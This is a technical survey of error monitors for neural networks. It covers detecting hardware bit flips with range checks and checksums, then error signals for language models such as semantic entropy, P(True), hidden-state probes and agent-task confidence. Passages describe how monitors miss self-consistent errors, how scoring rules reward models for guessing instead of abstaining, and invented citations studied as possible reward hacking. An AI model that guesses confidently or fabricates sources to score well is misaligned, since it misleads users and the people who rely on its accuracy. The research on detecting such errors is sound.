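
A soft error, such as a flipped bit, leaves the hardware intact and disappears once the system rewrites the value. A stuck-at fault holds a bit permanently at 0 or 1. A fault in a weight affects every image until someone reloads the weights, whereas a flipped activation affects only the current image. Faulty logic can also compute a wrong product from correct numbers.

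### Recording and enforcing activation ranges

Range supervision uses interval monitors to catch these enormous values. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues tested it on three image classifiers in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They recorded activation ranges on 143,000 training images and added layers to each network to check that activations stayed within those ranges. The upper bounds were low, between 1 and 45 in ResNet-50 and between 20 and 360 in VGG-16.

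To measure detection, they flipped one random bit per image, 10,000 times, and repeated the experiment ten times. Only about 2% of flips turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The table leaves out runs that ended in infinity or NaN, which a separate check catches.

| Network | Flipped value | Detection rate | Share of alarms with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weight | 99.7% | 99.7% |
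| VGG-16 | Weight | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| AlexNet | Weight | 98.9% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Activation | 100% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16 | Activation | 100% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet | Activation | 99.4% | 91.3% |

These rates are far above those of any monitor for ordinary errors because of the number format. Trained weights are close to zero, so their top exponent bit is 0 and the next three are almost always 1. Flipping one of those three makes the weight smaller, and flipping a lower bit changes it little. Over 99% of the wrong answers from weight faults therefore came from flips of the top bit, which produce values that any range check would catch. Activations vary more, so other bits matter too, and for AlexNet the top bit caused only a quarter of the wrong answers from activation faults.

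The added layers can also replace an out-of-range value and let the network continue. Ten flips among the sign and exponent bits of VGG-16's weights made 65% of previously correct answers wrong. Clipping each out-of-range activation to its upper bound reduced this to 53.5%, while setting it to zero reduced it to 0.5%. A weight in a convolutional network applies at every position in the image, so one bad weight can push a whole map of activations to the bound. Zero is probably closer to the correct value for most of those activations.

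### A safety case built on range supervision

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. The one that Geissler and colleagues outline has a top-level goal, sufficient safety in the presence of soft errors, and three goals beneath it: the system detects critical soft errors, mitigates them, and doesn't make the remaining errors more severe. For each type of fault, they estimate the probability of a loss as

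*P*(loss) = *P*(fault) × [(1 − *P*(detection)) + (1 − *P*(mitigation))]

They multiply this by the severity of the loss and add up the results. If a fault occurs once in a million hours, and detection and mitigation each succeed 99% of the time, the formula gives one loss in 50 million hours.

The detection rates support the first of the three goals, and the results of resetting values support the second. For the third, Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images. They counted a misclassification as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for example by labelling a pedestrian as a car or as background. Without protection, ten weight faults caused critical misclassifications in 12% of images, but almost none occurred when the added layers set excessive values to zero. Activation faults caused fewer misclassifications, but over three quarters of them were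 critical because these faults tended to make the network classify objects as background.

The argument also depends on four stated assumptions: the fault rate is known, the simulated faults resemble real ones, the number format has eight exponent bits, and a fallback or repeated run is available when the network produces infinity or NaN. Even with range supervision, ten weight faults led to infinity or NaN in 22% of runs on VGG-16 and 26% on AlexNet, so a heavily corrupted system would often depend on the fallback.

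### Eight-bit networks and DeepDyve

Many embedded systems store weights and activations as 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127, to save memory and energy. Flipping the first bit of 40 gives −88 and flipping the second gives 104, both of which are ordinary values. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) reports that the recorded bounds in such networks were the limits of the format, so range checks missed almost every wrong activation.

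A small change to a weight can cause a large error in the output, because the change is multiplied by the activation. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 100 runs with random bit flips in an 8-bit language model. Most runs were close to normal, but in five the model predicted text far worse. In the failures that the study traced, the flipped weights were ones that multiply an unusually large activation, which was about 6 while its neighbours were within 0.2 of zero.

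*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares answers instead of activations. It uses a much smaller network, trained to imitate the large one, and both process every image. The system accepts the large network's answer if the two agree. Otherwise, it runs the large network again and accepts the second answer, even if the small network still disagrees. The table compares this method with a range check after random bit flips in 8-bit networks. The range check's bounds were 10% wider than the recorded ones.

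| Images | Range check, detection rate | DeepDyve, detection rate | DeepDyve, extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 75.9% | 9.1% |
| Traffic signs | 3.2% | 94.9% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 80.8% | 27.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.7% | 83.0% | 36.8% |

On CIFAR-10, most of DeepDyve's extra computation comes from repeating the large network's run needlessly. The small network takes less than 1% of the large one's computation, but it disagrees with the large one on 8.4% of images when there is no fault. In the paper's summary, Li and colleagues claim a 90% reduction in risk for about 10% more computation, but this doesn't hold for every row of the table. On CIFAR-100, DeepDyve came close to those figures only after they gave zero weight to errors in the 75% of classes where the network was least precise.

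Repeating the run helps only if the fault has gone. Li and colleagues assume that the same fault won't occur twice in a row, which is reasonable for a flipped activation. But a flipped weight stays in memory, so the second run can repeat the wrong answer, which DeepDyve then accepts. The system would have to reload the weights before repeating the run.

### Fault alarms from logits and layer sums

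Computing the maximum logit, the largest raw score before softmax, takes less computation than running a second network. *Open-Set Recognition* (Gavarini, Stucchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an unusually low maximum logit reveals a hardware fault. The network tested, ResNet-20, has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each. Any bit can be stuck at 0 or 1, so there are about 17 million possible faults. The researchers injected a random sample of 16,609 faults, one at a time, and removed outputs containing infinity or NaN. The table gives the share of changed answers detected using each score on CIFAR-10.

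| Score | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 33.9% | 72.6% | 85.6% |
| Energy score | 33.3% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| OpenMax | 2.2% | 38.9% | 89.7% |
| ODIN | 20.8% | 85.7% | 96.3% |

OpenMax compares the logits with their averages for correctly classified training images. ODIN adjusts the image to raise the top score and runs the network again, which more than triples the computation. Gavarini and colleagues acknowledge that running three copies of the network can work better with that much computation. Checking the maximum logit takes almost no extra computation, but a threshold that detected every changed answer also flagged 69% of unchanged answers on CIFAR-10 and 98% on house numbers. One reason may be that the alarm responds only to low values, so it misses faults that inflate the logit of a wrong answer.

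More recent work uses all the logits. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, trained a small second network to recognise combinations of logits that a corrupted network produces. In one example, a damaged digit classifier mistook a 5 for a 7. Its score for 6 was among the highest, although a real 7 normally scores lowest on 6. Across five image classifiers, the second network detected between 91% and 95% of errors from single bit flips, with false alarm rates of 2.6% to 12%. It added only 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters.

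These figures may be optimistic for the three CIFAR-10 networks. For each class, the data contained 17,200 sets of logits from fewer than 6,000 images, so the same images must have appeared several times. A random split would put some of them in both the training and validation data. All five experiments also used only images that the intact network classifies correctly. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 19% of its images even without a fault, and the published rates don't show how the second network would handle those.

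Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, combine a check on hidden layers with one on the logits. They add up the activations after each convolutional layer and raise an alarm if a sum is more than six standard deviations above the average for a reference layer. This caught 98.5% of the wrong answers caused by stuck-at faults in ResNet-20, but only 17% of the faults that could cause a wrong answer. A fault in a top exponent bit corrupts the answers for many images, while most other harmful faults corrupt only a few. A permanent fault that rarely causes a wrong answer can therefore go undetected for a long time.

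To find these faults, the second step looks for answers with a small logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, because these are the easiest to change. About 5.5% of images have such a small margin. For each one, the system runs stored test images whose fault-free answers are known, and any different answer reveals a fault. Using five test images raised the share of harmful faults detected to 87%, and using 21 raised it to 92.5%. According to the paper's formula, five test images add about 28% to the computation and 21 add about 116%.

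Networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 are harder to monitor, because a flip changes only a sign. *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024) adds a second output layer, trained so that its largest value is close to 1 when the network is intact. An alarm based on this value flagged nearly every input once random bit flips had severely damaged the network. But with 5% of the weights stuck, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 2% and the alarm flagged only about 20% of inputs, compared with 9.7% without faults.

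### Checksums for weights and matrix products

Weights should stay the same after training, so a system can store a checksum, such as their sum, and recompute it later. A mismatch shows that a weight or the stored checksum has changed, although two changes can cancel out. Error-correcting memory stores enough extra bits to also repair a single flipped bit. According to *SANAI* (2026), this uses considerable memory and energy, so some schemes store the extra bits inside the weights. None of these checks detects errors in the arithmetic performed with the weights.

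A checksum over a matrix product does. Most of a network's work consists of multiplying a matrix of activations, *A*, by a matrix of weights, *B*. Take

- *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- their product *C* with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The rows of *C* add up to 41 and 93. These sums can also be calculated without *C*. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by the vector of these two sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a fault changes the 50 in *C* to 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of the expected 93, and the mismatch of 8 reveals the error.

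A second checksum can locate the error. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a version that multiplies each column by its position before adding. For the second row, this gives 43 + 2 × 50 = 143 when the product is correct and 159 after the fault. Dividing this difference of 16 by the first checksum's difference of 8 gives 2, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 8 from that entry corrects it. If several errors fall in the same row, this calculation can give the wrong column.

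For two square matrices with 4,096 rows, the simple check needs less than 0.1% as many operations as the multiplication itself. The extra memory traffic can be a more serious problem. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that language models already spend much of their time waiting for memory, and proposes checking only the most sensitive layers. Attention layers, where a language model combines information from different words, need a rearranged calculation. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) provides one.

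The row sums of *B* should come from the original weights. If the system computes them from weights that are already corrupt, both calculations use the same wrong numbers and their results match, so the check misses the corruption.

In integer arithmetic, the two routes agree exactly when nothing is wrong, so checksums suit the 8-bit networks in which range checks fail. Floating-point numbers need a tolerance because rounding makes the two results differ slightly. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) shows that the usual formula for this tolerance fails for large matrices in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits but only seven fraction bits. Khosla instead measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free products on one graphics card and set the threshold to give an estimated one false alarm per million products.

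With this threshold, the check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the three lowest fraction bits. Missing those flips may not matter much, since Geissler and colleagues found no wrong answers from flips in fraction bits. Because many computing errors leave the answer unchanged, *ReaLM* (2025) relaxes the check so that small errors don't trigger needless recomputation.

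### What a hardware alarm means

An activation of 10³⁸ is a much clearer sign of a fault than an unusual pattern of active units. Pixel values and intact weights are bounded, so an intact image classifier can't produce such a value. Geissler and colleagues infer what happened to a value from its size. Flipping the second exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 2⁶⁴, so if an activation exceeds its upper bound by more than that factor, only a flip of the top exponent bit can have caused it. The original value must then have been below 2, and one of their methods resets the activation to zero.

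A value just above the bound is more ambiguous, because an unfamiliar image could also produce it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, even ordinary CIFAR-10 test images triggered false alarms from the range check 0.04% of the time. At 30 images a second, that would be about 43 false alarms an hour, probably far more than the number of real faults. Geissler and colleagues had no false alarms on 1,000 test images without faults, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%. The maximum logit is even more ambiguous, because an unfamiliar or difficult image can lower it just as a fault does.

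Fault injection gives researchers as many known errors as they can afford to simulate, whereas people who study ordinary errors have to wait for the network to make them. The usual formula for the number of injections is

*n* = *Z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

where *e* is the margin of error, *p* is the proportion to be estimated, and *Z* is 2.576 for 99% confidence. With *p* at 0.5, the most cautious choice, a margin of one percentage point requires about 16,600 injections, which is roughly how many Gavarini and colleagues used. This margin applies to the share of faults that change an answer. The detection rate depends only on those faults, so it is less certain.

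The margin also assumes that real faults are like the injected ones. Khosla flips bits in a finished product and says that the results don't describe faults in silicon. Real faults may be harder to catch. Khosla cites tests by Ma and colleagues (2025) on 15 faulty machines from a production system, in which a checksum failed to flag the corruption on 14. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors small enough to pass for rounding. A 99% detection rate for random bit flips therefore can't be assumed for a failing processor without evidence about how that processor fails.

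These checks do not detect errors that the network learned in training. If an intact network classifies a cyclist as a pedestrian, its activations stay within their ranges and every checksum matches. DeepDyve's small network might produce a different answer, but the system would then rerun the large network, get the same answer as before and accept it.

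## Token probabilities and internal states in language models

A classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer in a single run. A language model generates its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each run assigns a probability to every possible next token. None of these values is the probability that the finished answer is true. To get an error signal for text, engineers combine the token probabilities, compare several answers to the same question, prompt the model to rate its own answer, or train a classifier on the hidden-layer activations.

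### From tokens to a score for the answer

At each position in the text, the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the sequence probability is their product, about 0.68. This is the probability of producing exactly that text when the software picks each token at random according to these probabilities.

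The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer, even if every token is easy to predict. Fifty tokens at 0.98 each have a sequence probability of 0.36. Engineers often correct for this with the geometric mean, which for a text of *L* tokens is the *L*-th root of the product. The geometric mean is 0.88 for the short answer and 0.98 for the fifty-token one.

Averaging token probabilities can hide a single doubtful token. Suppose a sentence has 49 tokens at 0.99 and one token, the last part of a date, at 0.3. The geometric mean is still 0.97, although the date may well be wrong. *HALT* (2026) analyses the token probabilities as a time series because a single average does not show where in the text the uncertainty rises.

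Token probabilities can also be low because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model might start with "Paris" (0.5), "It" (0.3, continuing "It's Paris") or "The" (0.2, continuing "The capital of France is Paris"), all of which lead to the same correct answer. The entropy of the first token is then 1.03 nats, close to the maximum for three options, and no wording can have a sequence probability above 0.5. A false answer with only one natural wording could easily score higher.

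### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with wording by computing the entropy over meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Most of their tests used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. A language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, judges whether one sentence entails another.
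3. Work out each group's share, either from the token probabilities or by counting answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares.

If ten answers are grouped by meaning into sets of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same and 2.30 if they all differed.

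Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and it sometimes gives the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D in response to the same question.

The grouping step can go wrong. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service, some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in different groups and reported high entropy, even though the answers didn't conflict and the reference answer was just the year.

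Longer texts need more preparation, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. They then averaged the semantic entropy across each claim's questions. On 150 claims about 21 people, this average detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

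### Asking the model and reading its hidden layers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for estimating the probability that an answer is true from a single token. A program samples an answer, shows the model the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The signal, called P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)".

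For the largest model tested, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) values were mostly close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated, and adding examples improved this. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Models of every size were better at evaluating answers from smaller models than answers at their own level.

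A simpler method is to have the model write its confidence as a number. That number can differ from the token probabilities. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments by Kumaran in which the written number was a better predictor of whether the model would later keep its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. Calibrated token probabilities tracked correctness.

Hidden layers offer more detail than any of these scores. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the hidden state (one layer's activations at a chosen token), and train a small classifier to predict from it whether the model's answer is right. Like ConfidNet for images, the classifier needs labelled mistakes to learn from.

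Kadavath and colleagues trained a related signal, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. They also retrained the whole model along with the added output, so P(IK) is not strictly a reading of an unchanged network. It is also not quite a measure of knowledge, because a model can be right by chance. If asked to "name a composite number from 1 to 100", a model that picks random numbers in that range will be right about three times in four.

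### How well the signals find errors

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. Semantic entropy's advantage over entropy over exact wordings supports the argument about phrasing, since the two methods differ mainly in that semantic entropy groups answers by meaning.

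A later comparison was much less favourable to semantic entropy. *BEACON* (2026) combines 31 features computed from repeated answers, paraphrased questions and written reasoning. It reports an AUROC of 0.81, about 0.23 higher than semantic entropy alone, which implies that semantic entropy scored only about 0.58. On yes/no questions, the combination scored 0.54, little better than chance. The per-dataset scores that *BEACON* highlights range from 0.54 to 0.75, all below the overall 0.81, so part of the overall figure may come from distinguishing easy datasets from hard ones. That would not help a system that handles only one kind of question.

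All these figures depend on an oracle, which for free text is usually another language model. Farquhar and colleagues checked their oracle against human judgements. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how models follow stated scoring rules, uses two different models as graders and a fixed rule that searches the reply for the correct answer. These precautions matter because grading mistakes can make the signal look more or less accurate than it is.

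### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling exposes an error only if the answers vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and all 15 samples matched it in meaning. The table gives the range of AUROC values for four models on trivia and science questions.

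| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. The rows for P(True) and the hidden-state classifiers are more informative, because nothing in the definition forces these methods to do worse on repeated errors, but they did for every model and both datasets.

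The classifiers trained on the same dataset also beat semantic entropy in six of eight comparisons on errors that vary, the kind semantic entropy was designed to detect. Farquhar and colleagues had found the reverse. This may be partly because their classifier was a logistic regression on the final hidden state, whereas Tan and colleagues trained a small network and chose the best layer on validation data.

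In tests on nine models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. This shift can lower the overall AUROC of semantic entropy even if its AUROC on each type of error stays the same. Suppose that it is 0.90 on errors that vary and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC over all errors is then 0.81 if a fifth of them are self-consistent, and 0.63 if three fifths are. A result from an older or smaller model may therefore overstate how well sampling can detect errors in its successor.

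A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues gave each answer to a second model, trained a classifier on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of the original classifier. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. In one test, a much larger second model gave a better signal than the model that wrote the answer (0.874 against 0.825), and combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.879.

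### Whether hidden-state classifiers transfer to new tasks

In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, training on trivia and testing on science questions, or the reverse, lowered the scores only moderately, but both datasets consist of short factual questions. P(IK) was tested on tasks that differed more from its training data. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on writing short programs, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Adding the other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on word problems, which were still left out of training, to 0.752.

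*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) suggests why classifiers transfer poorly between tasks. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction in the space of activations. In that study, classifiers trained on different tasks used almost entirely different activations, and their directions were nearly at right angles. Some pairs of tasks overlapped more, and classifiers transferred better between those.

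The choice of layer also matters, and a test on the training task may not reveal a bad choice. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained classifiers to separate true from false statements of simple facts, and from the fourth layer onwards they did so almost perfectly. On negated versions of the same statements, the classifiers from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning that they almost always gave false statements higher truth scores than true ones. A monitor built on them would have rejected the correct statements and accepted the wrong ones. Classifiers from the middle layers worked on both versions.

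However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four. The studies used different tasks, models and layers, so their findings don't strictly contradict each other. But an engineer cannot infer from success on one set of questions that a classifier will work on another.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether a classifier trained to recognise true statements could also detect citations that a language model had invented. The classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.95 on its own validation data but scored 0.434 on the citations, where no layer did better than 0.528. The researchers interpret this as a failure of transfer, not as proof that the hidden layers contain no sign of the invention. A classifier trained on citations did find such a signal.

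Citations also allow a partial acceptance test, since a program can look up whether a source exists. Checking whether the source supports the claim is much harder. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test on research questions with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded. With web search, the rate of references that failed the existence check fell from 38.6% to 7%, but the rate of claims that their sources did not support fell only from 83.9% to 29.5%.

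### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. The first stage minimises cross-entropy loss, so the argument about loss and true probabilities applies to the next token. The argument applies less obviously to the meaning of a whole answer.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training a model to predict tokens often also calibrates its confidence in the meaning of its answers. Suppose that on some kind of question a model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Slightly lowering the probability of every wording with that meaning would reduce the loss, so training should already have made this adjustment. The model can make it only if its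 probabilities for the first token can depend on which answer it is likely to give. The researchers prove parts of this argument and support the rest with experiments.

They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. In more than 650 experiments covering mathematics and factual questions, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion weights. Two changes upset this:

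- **Post-training on preferences.** Many assistants were overconfident. For one 7-billion-weight model, the researchers could compare three stages. The base model and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was not. Imitation still minimises cross-entropy loss, but training on preferences does not.
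- **Written reasoning.** When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%. The explanation fits the theory, since a model that has to work out its answer cannot take account of that answer in its first token.

Sources disagree about which training stage harms calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that identifies instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning by imitation did little harm, but they compared models from only one family, so their result can't settle the question. The conversation format also contributes. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), assistants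 are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

Poor calibration is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant trained with human feedback seemed very badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that a temperature can't correct. For example, training could concentrate the probability so strongly that all the sampled answers agree, whether or not they are right. Semantic entropy would then be 0 for every question, and no later adjustment of the scores could separate wrong answers from right ones.

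### Why training and scoring reward guessing

A model could in principle reject an input itself by answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains in two steps why models so often give a wrong answer instead.

The first step concerns base models. Suppose that the training text mentions many people's birthdays but not a particular woman's. A model trained to predict such text will spread its probability over the possible dates, and a date sampled from it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues generalise this by using the model as a classifier that calls a text valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. The classifier faces an equal mix of valid texts and random false ones, and its error rate limits how well the model can do at writing:

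error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false responses, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text at that threshold. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, and δ should be small after normal training. If nothing in the data reveals the date, the classifier is wrong almost half the time and the model is almost always wrong. They also derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

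Guesses of this kind can vary when the question is repeated, and semantic entropy detects that variation. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one co-author's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. A model could, however, give the same wrong answer every time if it copied a common misconception from its training text. Tan and colleagues suggest this as one possible source of self-consistent errors.

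The second step concerns post-training and the tests developers use to compare models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined score answers this way, and the other gives some credit for abstaining.

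Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and with *t* = 0.75 it is 3. (The paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) This is Chow's rule in a different form, with the cost of a rejection set at 1 − *t*.

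*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the same argument. Commentators have mostly accepted the point about incentives. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* compares the model to a pupil who loses nothing by guessing in an exam. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who manages IBM's language models, cautions that a model that always answers "I don't know" is also of little use. In the same article, Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, warns that rewarding abstention during the first stage of training might have other undesirable effects.

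OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, instead reads the paper as redefining what people should use language models for, as working aids rather than substitutes for an encyclopaedia. The two readings are compatible, since a model that abstains often enough to avoid errors will leave many questions unanswered.

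The analysis shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but does not measure how much of the guessing in current models results from this. New scoring rules alone would also not be enough. To follow a threshold of 0.9, a model has to separate answers with a 95% chance of being right from those with an 80% chance, and post-training tends to distort its estimates of these chances.

### Models behind a commercial interface

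Many engineers cannot read the values these methods need, because most commercial interfaces expose neither token probabilities nor hidden states, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026). They can still sample several answers and count them, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available at the time. In their tests on open models, counting worked about as well as using the probabilities. Engineers can also have the model write a confidence value, which, unlike P(True), does not need a token probability.

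Another option is to run the finished text through an open model and read that model's token probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that this measures the uncertainty of the second model, not the one that wrote the text, which can bias the result. The objection is sound if the aim is to learn about the first model, but the difference between the models can be useful for finding errors, as Tan and colleagues' experiments with a second model showed.

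### Long agent tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, such as searching a customer database, changing a booking and reporting back. Each step depends on the text of the earlier ones, so an early mistake can spread. If an agent picks the wrong customer at step 2, every later action may be sensible and highly probable for that customer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors at different steps are therefore correlated, and that a confidence score for the last step comes too late.

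Scoring a whole task requires combining the scores of its steps, and the best method is not obvious. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists several options, including the sum, a weighted average, the least confident step and the last step. If an agent picks the wrong customer, the average and the last step might both look normal, while the least confident step could reveal the mistake. But in a long task, a harmless step will often have a low score too.

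In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested such signals with five models on 478 tasks, including handling requests from airline, shop and telephone customers. Scores from token probabilities were unreliable. In 91 of 240 combinations of score, model and type of task, the AUROC was below 0.5, so failed runs tended to have higher confidence than successful ones. For one model on telephone tasks, the sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all steps and 0.23 when taken from only the first, but no rule for combining the steps worked in every case.

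The other signals require more resources, and all except agreement between the final messages did better on average. The table gives the mean AUROC for the best version of each signal.

| Signal | Extra work per task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.628 |
| The model's judgement of its own run | one more call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between the actions in repeated runs | three more runs | 0.705 |
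| Agreement between the final messages | three more runs | 0.603 |
| Agreement between the outcomes, as judged by a second model | three more runs | 0.686 |

These averages are somewhat inflated because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best version for each model and type of task after seeing the results. The averages also hide large differences, with P(True) scoring between 0.75 and 0.85 on a general set of tool-use tasks but between 0.23 and 0.66 on airline tasks. The individual airline figures are uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks.

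Agreement between runs does not indicate success when an agent keeps making the same kind of mistake. On telephone tasks, one model succeeded only 11% of the time, so most of the comparisons were between two failed runs, and agreement between outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34.

Bouchard and Chauhan computed all the scores in the table after the runs had ended, when the agent might already have cancelled the wrong booking. They also tried a method closer to a run-time check, keeping the conversation so far and resampling only the next action. On airline tasks with one model, this reached an AUROC of at most 0.588. Repeating whole runs gave a stronger signal, but it multiplies the computation, and in a live system each repetition could change real bookings unless it is simulated.

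## How a system acts on the signal

A monitor can flag an output that is probably wrong, but it seldom supplies the right one. The value of an alarm therefore depends on what the rest of the system can do without that output.

### Turning wrong answers into missing ones

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a classifier as one part of a larger system. That system can easily notice a missing answer and react in time, but it usually passes on a wrong answer because it looks like any other. A fail-controlled classifier can reject its own outputs, ideally all the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. The monitor that triggers these rejections normally adds no correct answers, and every false alarm removes one. A component that rejects everything makes no errors but is useless, as Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues point out in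 an earlier paper with the same main title.

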